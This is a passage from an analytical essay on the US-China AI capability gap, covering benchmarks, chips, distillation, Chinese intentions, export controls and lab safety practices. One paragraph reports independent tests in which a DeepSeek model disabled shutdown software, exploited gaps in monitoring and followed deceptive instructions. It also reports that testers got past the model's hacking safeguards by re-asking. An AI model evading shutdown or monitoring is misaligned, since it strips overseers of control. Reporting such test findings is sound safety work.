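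If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance on some task, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, a 93% chance, and the gap is 43 percentage points. If the task is so easy that DeepSeek's model has a 97% chance, GPT-5.5's chance is 99.8%, and the gap is under 3 points. The difference in ability is the same in both cases. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their results are less extreme, but they follow this pattern:

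| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Fixing known software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
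| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

An analyst could truthfully report a gap of 3 points or 39 from the same evaluation.

Percentages can mislead even on a test with no maximum score. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7%. That figure seems to be the 39-point lead on the Arena leaderboard divided by a top score of about 1,450. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every model's score wouldn't change the predictions of which answer people prefer, but it would cut the percentage lead to 1.6%.

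A large gap in scores can also correspond to a lag of only a few months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Yet CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model four months older. American models had improved very quickly at hacking that spring.

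### Choosing the tests

DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. DeepSeek does not seem to have invented its numbers, since CAISI ran the model on rented servers and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on one of the science tests. Most of the disagreement came from which tests each side used. DeepSeek's report left out several on which the model did badly, including the abstract puzzles and the hacking challenges. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

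CAISI has never published PortBench, so no developer can have trained a model on its questions. DeepSeek's model came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the published software test but was 34 points behind on PortBench. We would expect this if developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. But Claude Opus 4.8 shows a similar pattern. It scored 87% to GPT-5.5's 81% on the published test, but 61% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench. Either American developers also tune their models, or the two tests measure different skills.

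Outsiders cannot check a secret test for faults, and CAISI is not a neutral party. NIST, the agency that houses it, describes it as part of an effort "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". That aim could bias the result in either direction, since a large gap makes American policy look successful and a small one supports calls for tighter controls. Epoch AI's index gives some support to CAISI's findings. It places DeepSeek V4 Pro within a point of GPT-5, and it places GLM-5.2 slightly below GPT-5.2. CAISI matched the two Chinese models with the same American ones. The two organisations share some public benchmarks, so the agreement is not fully independent.

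CAISI's eight-month figure also depended on which Chinese model it chose. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Epoch AI gave a higher score to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier.

Small details of a test can also change the result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without Z.ai's specific instructions for formatting its answers. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot reported Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, which usually means generating much more text than American models did on similar tests. He guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind and probably weaker in practice than on benchmarks.

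*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports part of that view. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so a government worried about cyberattacks could not dismiss it as far behind. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in what a criminal could do with the publicly available models may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

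### Unreleased models and faked progress

Most measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models compare publicly available ones. American developers sometimes keep a stronger model to themselves or a few partners for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Counting restricted models nearly doubled GLM-5.2's gap on ExploitBench, from 19 points behind GPT-5.5 to 36 points behind Mythos Preview. Chinese developers can also hold models back, and outsiders have no good way to tell which side is holding back more.

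Missy Cummings's warning that AI advances are easy to fake applies to some claims more than others. A company can keep refilming a demonstration until it works, train on a benchmark's questions, or report only its best results. If it offers a model only through a website, it could even pass customers' questions to someone else's model. Cheating is much harder when a company publishes the weights, because testers can run the model on their own computers and give it questions the company has never seen. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, their abilities are easier to verify than those of the best American models.

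Claims about how a company made a model are harder to check, because nobody can read the number of chips or the training cost from the weights. A company might understate both to look clever, as many people suspected DeepSeek of doing, or to hide chips it was not supposed to have. It might also overstate them to attract investors.

### Chips, money, power and staff

Analysts can also estimate what a rival should be able to build from the computing power it has. Chinese developers get theirs from chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, chips they rent abroad and chips made in China. Smugglers hide their sales, and for smuggled chips alone, the high end of Epoch AI's estimate is more than five times the low end.

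Analysts can overestimate China's legal chip purchases if they count permitted sales as completed ones. Nvidia was permitted to sell H200 chips to China but had not sold any there by late April 2026, according to eyeonchina's blog post *Where Are They Now*. Chinese factories have not made up the shortfall. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Egypt Independent, says Chinese AI developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers.

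The chip shortage matters most for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. If one Nvidia H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second (a rough assumption), that takes about 120,000 chip-days, or two months on 2,000 chips. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips is 145 times as many chips as that. Epoch AI's more speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which would take 100,000 chips almost five months, and few Chinese companies could spare that many.

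Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in 2026 because it was so short of computing power, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarises Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). The company had just released the best Chinese model.

Chinese developers also have less money to spend. Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in a single year, according to Caixin Global. These figures show only a rough difference in scale, because they compare one company's budget with a whole country's private investment and leave out Chinese state money. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, doubts that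 China's AI industry will make a profit before 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete for customers there.

Electricity and staff look much less scarce. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling (again an assumption), the 660,000 in the middle estimate of smuggled chips would use about 0.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which is very critical of Chinese developers, accepts that China's talent, energy and data give them the resources to rival American companies. An analyst would expect China to be level or ahead if they counted engineers and power stations, but years behind if they counted chips.

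### What a hundredfold advantage means

Lin Junyang, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times more compute than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated a smaller gap between the two countries as a whole, with the United States receiving about seven times as much new compute as China. Both could be right, because China divides its chips among dozens of developers, and one Chinese company may therefore face a much wider gap than the country does. However, Lin had no way to inspect American companies' data centres, and a developer asking for more chips has a reason to stress how few it has.

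A model trained with a hundred times as much compute may be only slightly better. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored less than one point higher on Epoch's index. Grok 4 came out four months earlier, and scores usually rise by almost 5 points in that time, but even with that adjustment the gap is small for such a large difference in compute. Newer methods can make up for a large shortfall in compute. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost two years earlier, and R1 scored more than 13 points higher.

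If compute were all that mattered, however, Chinese developers would be further behind than they are. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 2.1 years behind, and one with a hundredth would be 4.2 years behind. The measured lag is four to eight months. Some of the difference is probably because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments that fail. Chinese developers can read published research, learn from their own larger pool of open models, and avoid approaches that others have found useless. They can also learn directly from American models.

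The compute ratio is a better guide to how many users a developer can serve and how much research it can do. A developer with ten times the compute can serve about ten times as many users with a similar model, or run ten times as many experiments of the same size. It can also try a very large training run without giving up everything else. These advantages may matter more for finding the next important method than for matching the last one. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, describes the leading American laboratories as betting that superior hardware will eventually yield transformative capabilities. That bet could still pay off even though the capability gap in 2026 is small.

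### The dispute over distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than learning to produce equally good answers from scratch. Companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

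On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. CNAS had argued in June that the ways Chinese developers made up for their lack of chips included distillation, smuggling chips and renting chips abroad. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* describes Anthropic's similar view. Anthropic sells the models in question and wants stricter export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. It also has records of who used its models and how, which outsiders lack.

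The Chinese side mostly defends distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a "widely accepted industry technique" and presents the American campaign against it as political. Chinese officials made the same argument in talks with American officials in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

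Public evidence fits the second view somewhat better. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled". He thinks Moonshot is closer to the Americans in the later stages of training, which shape how a model answers, than in the first stage, when the model learns from a huge body of text. Distillation would help most with the later stages. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American companies block many requests for working attacks, so a Chinese developer would find it harder to collect good examples. But GLM-5.2 was, if anything, closer to American models in hacking than overall, which doesn't fit this explanation. Chinese laboratories also publish detailed papers, which suggests that they do research of their own.

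### Whether a follower can take the lead

If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, Chinese developers depend on the American companies they are trying to catch, because they can't copy a model until they can use it. They should stay a few months behind for as long as those companies keep releasing models, and fall further back if the companies block access or stop releasing their best models. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, among the reasons Chinese models may fall behind.

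The measured gap might not show such a fall at first. Suppose an American company releases a model three months after finishing it, and a Chinese company needs four more months to match it (the numbers are invented). Anyone comparing public models would report a lag of four months, but the real lag would be seven. If the American company began to hold its models for nine months before release, the real lag would rise to thirteen months, and the published figure would still be four.

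If Chinese developers' own research explains most of their progress, a small gap is a much stronger sign that one of them could move ahead. A developer that distills a stronger model may also surpass it by training the copy further through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this takes a lot of compute, which these companies lack. Recorded Future reached a similar judgment in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025). It put China three to six months behind and expected Chinese models to lead at times in some areas, but considered a lasting Chinese lead by 2030 unlikely.

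Some observations would help decide between the two explanations. Heavy dependence on copying would seem less likely if a Chinese model clearly did something no released American model could do, or if the gap stayed the same for a year after American companies cut off access. If Chinese progress slowed soon after a cut-off, that would support the American official's view, provided chip supplies had not tightened at the same time. In late 2026 the US government was tightening both together, so even a clear slowdown would not show which restriction had caused it.

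## Reading Chinese intentions from documents and interviews

A Chinese developer might be able to take the lead in AI without making that its main aim. Americans who oppose slowing down usually assume that leading is the main aim. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that the United States can slow down only if China does, and that China won't. He adds that many people who defend American strategy this way begin by saying they are not China experts.

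### The case against a race to AGI

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the race story "powerful, yet misleading" and argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. Kyle Chan makes a fuller case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He thinks Chinese companies compete mainly to make models cheaper to run, get them widely used and build them into phones, cars and robots. He says they talk less about AGI than American companies do, though he names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions.

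State plans fit this view. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for 70% "deep integration" of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not mention competition or the United States. A manufacturing plan from January 2026 calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and three to five general-purpose industrial models in factories by 2027. Officials could meet all these targets even if no Chinese model surpassed the best American one.

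Nobody outside China has found a central AGI project either. According to American Affairs, the central government has not yet settled on a single approach. China's national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), while Chan puts four American companies' planned AI spending for 2026 at $650 billion. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan, but that sum covers everything from chips to applications.

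This evidence describes what the government is doing, but not why. The USCC leaves open whether China prefers its approach or has merely adapted to its shortage of chips.

### The case for one

For DeepSeek at least, Liang has explicitly answered USCC's question. In July 2026 an account of his four-hour meeting with investors leaked. According to 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on the leak, he said AGI was DeepSeek's only main line of work. He described a series of steps: models that reason, then agents that carry out tasks, then models that keep learning after training, then AI that improves itself, and finally robots. He also hoped to cut the gap with American developers to six months or even three. In another report of the meeting, 台灣產經新聞網's *DeepSeek押注AGI路線* (2026), he denied that DeepSeek's efficiency was a matter of philosophy. He said the company believed in larger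 models but lacked the computing power to build them.

*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, shows that such ambitions extend beyond one company. Wu argues that AI will learn from the physical world, improve its own training and eventually surpass what people have taught it. According to *American Affairs*, the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have publicly said that AGI is their mission. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also includes a promise to "explore pathways" towards AGI.

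Qian's most useful evidence concerns work that its developers do not call a race to AGI. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, described a system that fed records of its own tool use back into training. The institute said the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories would call this work an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but neither Chinese organisation used the term.

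By November, leaders of China's AI field were talking openly about self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement a very plain idea. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. It shows that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, but this might lead the government either to hurry or to become more careful.

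The two camps are partly talking about different people. The plans and budgets show what the state pays for, and the interviews show what some founders and scientists want. Qian thinks the scientists are slowly influencing the state. One of them briefed the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, in April 2025. But she describes the government as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will decide everything. The public evidence supports her. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government is helping them without organising a race.

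### What each actor wants

The party leadership wants growth, technological self-reliance and political control. USCC links the push for widespread AI use to slow growth and an ageing population, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on widespread use that they can monitor and steer. These aims limit one another, because wider use gives models more chances to say something forbidden. Xi Jinping also limited his own options when he publicly endorsed open AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

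No ministry controls AI policy alone, and each looks after its own responsibilities. The commerce ministry regulates technology exports, the state planning agency screens foreign takeovers, the cyberspace regulator polices content, and the industry ministry sets standards and factory targets. An official in any of them can succeed without bringing AGI closer.

Local officials have clearer incentives. Visitors to the Shanghai conference learned that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). They also need visible results before their terms end. Hangzhou, home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open-source and 5 million for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to *American Affairs*. Local governments also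 want shares in start-ups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers distrust state ownership.

The large companies usually use their models to sell something else. Graylin explains that Alibaba published its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, while ByteDance keeps its Doubao chatbot closed and competes for Chinese users. Text chatbots earn little in China, so both companies need other income to pay for expensive research.

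Start-ups depend more on investors, and their businesses differ widely. Graylin estimates that Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own computers, while MiniMax earns about 70% from customers abroad who use its models over the internet. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and the state now owns part of it, according to Graylin and Triolo's report. Any of these companies can use a promise of AGI to raise money, but not to obtain chips.

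The public record is thinnest on the military. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devotes an annex to Zhipu and the armed forces' cyber branch, so the boundary between civilian and military work is a real concern. Graylin argues that armed forces gain most from models they can certify and fit into their operations, which are seldom the newest. If Chinese commanders agree, they will press developers for reliability and secrecy more than speed. China and the United States have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which places some formal limits on what commanders can do.

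### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, presents the draft as a routine update that would protect core technology. Many foreign observers wondered whether China was closing its AI industry to the world.

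The details suggest something narrower. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three tests for a large model, any of which would make its core technology subject to restriction:

- training used at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it;
- the model ranks among the world's ten best.

The draft exempts technology that a company has already published. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence, because Baidu has kept it closed. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The controls would mainly apply when a company transfers unpublished technology, installs it on foreign servers or comes under foreign control.

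An analyst who treated China as a single actor would have struggled to predict its approach to AI exports. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that the spread of Chinese open-weight models is a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. If so, the government should have left exports alone. In July, however, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. An analyst who instead concluded that China had decided to hoard its technology would have expected a much broader ban.

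The actors' separate interests explain the draft better. The AI agent company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and 荣 thinks the case was a major reason for the new controls. By the summer, the commerce ministry was consulting companies on the same problem. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the ministry was concerned with keeping Western buyers from acquiring advanced technology and leading start-ups. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

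Companies had good reasons to oppose the strictest option. MiniMax would have lost most of its revenue if foreigners could no longer use its models online, and a ban on publishing models would have hurt Alibaba's effort to attract cloud customers. Such a ban would also have embarrassed Xi, who had just praised openness. The draft does not restrict online access or published models, but it gives the ministries control over takeovers and transfers.

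In July, leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. He thought the laboratories might not know about the plan, officials might disagree about it, or the plan might be narrower than reported. The October draft supports the last explanation, though a dispute among officials could also have led to a narrow rule. Trade may also have played a part. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a former American trade negotiator, Wendy Cutler, who saw the draft as a sign that the truce between the two countries was fragile.

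The case that these actors bargained their way to the draft rests on the months of consultation, the conflicting accounts and the hurried reassurance afterwards. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television responded to the rumour that China was closing off its AI to other countries. The account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The draft itself does not prove that bargaining took place, because a single careful planner might also give away finished models and protect the companies that make them.

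### How Chinese developers handle safety

Chinese AI developers face more rules before launch than American ones do, although American companies that justify a safety tradeoff by pointing to China often suggest that they face few. Most of the Chinese rules address dangers other than the ones these tradeoffs involve. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a "dual filing" system for AI services open to the public. Developers must tell regulators about their risk management, data protection, human oversight, security testing and control of forbidden content.

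Regulators enforce such rules even when this hurts large companies. In July 2026 new measures took effect for chatbots that imitate people and form emotional bonds with users. ByteDance and Alibaba switched off customised agents in their main apps, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Zhao adds in *China's new AI rules* that China introduced rules on AI ethics and on agents the same month.

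The officials behind these rules worry mainly about information and social stability. Graylin's contacts told him that regulators and laboratories give little attention to weapons misuse, and that laboratories largely leave loss of control over AI out of their priorities. Developers treat safety as obeying the rules. Several said that American chip controls made this worse, because a company short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly. They may be right, but they also wanted the chips, so they had a reason to criticize the controls.

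Paul Triolo, writing in the same report, saw more progress. China's national framework for AI safety, revised in September 2025, already lists loss of human control among the risks, though it is guidance, not law. Triolo describes a growing network of institutes that test advanced models, of which the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most technically capable. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release. It also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

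Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the models, but the companies had published them by launch day for only nine. It found no safety disclosure for 813. Companies may have tested privately, and a count of releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. Even so, an outsider who wants to know whether a particular Chinese model is safe usually has to test it.

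Outside tests of DeepSeek's models have had mixed results. A Chinese safety group found in October that the latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions. But AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that during long tasks the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. The newsletter AI Under Heaven says British government testers got past DeepSeek's safeguards against hacking requests by asking again.

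A Chinese rival may therefore not be free to release whatever it likes as soon as it is ready. An American company could still reasonably doubt that the rival has spent months testing for the dangers that worry the American company's safety team.

### How this evidence can mislead

Official plans would not reveal a secret programme, just as Soviet health plans would not have revealed Biopreparat's biological weapons work. A secret AGI project would be harder to hide than Biopreparat's work because it would need so many scarce chips, but analysts cannot rule one out from the published plans.

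Translation causes misunderstandings even when nobody is hiding anything. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. USCC says Chinese documents use it for broadly capable systems and do not imply human-level intelligence. Qian accepts that reading for 2017 but not for 2026, because the new Five-Year Plan lists the term separately from "general-purpose large models". Her argument is good, but it rests on the wording of a single passage. English readers also see only what somebody has chosen to translate. Translators are more likely to choose a warning about human survival than a plan for steel mills.

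Founders have a financial reason to promote their companies. By the time Liang's remarks leaked, DeepSeek had raised about 51 billion yuan ($7 billion) and was preparing to list its shares. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that by October it was seeking at least $12 billion more. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, explained his path to AGI in an interview just before his company listed its shares. Liang's refusal to build video generators or chase users is better evidence of his intentions than his words, because DeepSeek gives up possible income as a result.

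Interviews can also contradict each other. After his July visit, Graylin reported that DeepSeek was moving towards models that handle images and sound because it considered this ability necessary for AGI. In the remarks leaked the same month, Liang called the ability a component and "not the main line". One account may be garbled, or people inside DeepSeek may disagree.

Even an accurate reading can soon be out of date. In December 2025 Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thanked God that China did not seem "AGI-pilled". Within a year *Qiushi* was discussing an intelligence explosion, and Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's own record of their meeting gave little detail.

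Analysts also tend to look for the terms they use themselves. Americans expect a rival to announce a race to AGI because American companies do. Qian points out that Chinese laboratories have no reason to use those words, and may do much the same research but call it industrial policy. Mirror-imaging could therefore lead analysts to underestimate a rival, as it did when they expected Soviet planners to neglect medium bombers.

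### Signs of a real race

The table compares what outsiders should see if the government were leading a race to AGI with what they should see if it preferred a slower strategy of spreading AI through the economy.

| What to watch | Government-led race | Slower strategy | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips inside China | Officials pool them for one or a few developers | Many developers compete for them | Dozens compete |
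| Foreign chips | Companies may buy all they can get | Officials protect Chinese chipmakers | Companies need approval to buy Nvidia's H200 |
| Training runs | Several above 10²⁶ calculations | Most far below that | Largest on USCC's list for 2025: 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Best models | Developers keep them secret | Developers publish or sell them | Moonshot and DeepSeek publish theirs |
| Official targets | Dates for new abilities | Shares of the economy using AI | Shares of the economy |
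| Safety and content rules | Leading developers get exemptions | Regulators enforce them on everyone | ByteDance and Alibaba switched off features |

All six currently point to the slower strategy, but some are stronger evidence than others. A company might stop publishing its models because it wants revenue or fears misuse, and weak developers may go bankrupt and leave their chips to a few survivors without any government order. A government order to pool chips would be much stronger evidence, since it would hurt large companies and the local governments that depend on them. Both would probably complain, and the companies' customers would notice worse service.

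Very large training runs would also be telling because they use up so much of what Chinese developers lack. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12.5 million seconds,

or nearly five months with every chip the company has. DeepSeek would have to stop serving customers and running experiments, or get many more chips from somewhere. If it did either, outsiders would have better evidence of its priorities than anything Liang told his investors.

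These signs would not reveal a race between companies that the government had no part in. Two Chinese start-ups could cut their testing to beat each other while every ministry was focused on factories. An American developer deciding whether to keep its three months of tests therefore has to find out whether DeepSeek or Moonshot is using AI to do more of its research, how soon it releases a model after training, and whether it is publishing safety results more or less often.

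## How American AI companies judge one another

An American AI developer's closest competitor is usually another American company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The American companies share a language, investors and many former employees, so they should judge one another better than they judge DeepSeek or Moonshot, but they have still made large mistakes.

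### OpenAI's fear of DeepMind

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies to it. In December 2015 Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others.

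Their rival was DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, which Google had bought in 2014. Musk wrote in 2016 that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Brockman and Sutskever recorded Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AI Directory reports from the 2026 trial that Brockman also recalled a dinner where Musk asked whether Hassabis was evil.

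The fear affected how the founders presented themselves. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google or Facebook were spending, and wanted to announce $1 billion. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and other donors gave just over $90 million. A rival that believed the $1 billion figure would have overestimated OpenAI's funds about sevenfold.

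OpenAI's founders were mostly right about DeepMind's ability. Musk compared DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play on a toy football field. But he overstated the gap. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Its resources did change when Microsoft invested $1 billion the next year, so the forecast wasn't simply wrong. Still, four years after he made it, Google was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI.

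Musk's belief about DeepMind's intentions has much less support. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking Google for more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google's researchers had also published the transformer, the neural network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. A company planning to keep AGI for itself would probably not have published it. The court documents can't settle the matter because they come mostly from Musk and OpenAI's founders, so they record what those people feared DeepMind would do rather than what it planned.

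Musk knew Hassabis and had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Knowing Hassabis may have made Musk a worse judge of him, since the political leaders Yarhi-Milo studied also tended to rely on vivid personal impressions. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that the control he wanted over OpenAI could produce the same kind of dictatorship he feared from Hassabis. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces the later lawsuit to that dispute.

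### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly because it could produce false or offensive answers. In January 2023 the same newspaper described a company presentation about "recalibrating" the risk Google was willing to take, and about a proposed "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether new products might cause harm.

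Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar" and asked the company not to launch it. Google opened it to the public in March.

Google was right that its rivals meant to compete with its search business. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. But this did little immediate damage to Google, whose search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023, and Bing gained very little of the market. ChatGPT did become a major competitor over the following years, so Google was mainly wrong about how quickly it had to act. It could probably have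 worked on Bard for a few more months without losing much, though nobody could be sure of that in December 2022.

OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT were less ambitious than Google's alarm implied. The company called it a research preview, and the New York Times reported that staff had about two weeks to prepare it. Some executives had wanted it out quickly because a rival might release a chatbot first. Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude months before, but was holding it back because it did not want to speed up the competition. The executives were right that a rival could release a chatbot first, but they overestimated Anthropic's willingness to do so.

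### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies now publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of a rival. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added such a clause in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so it promises to:

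- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

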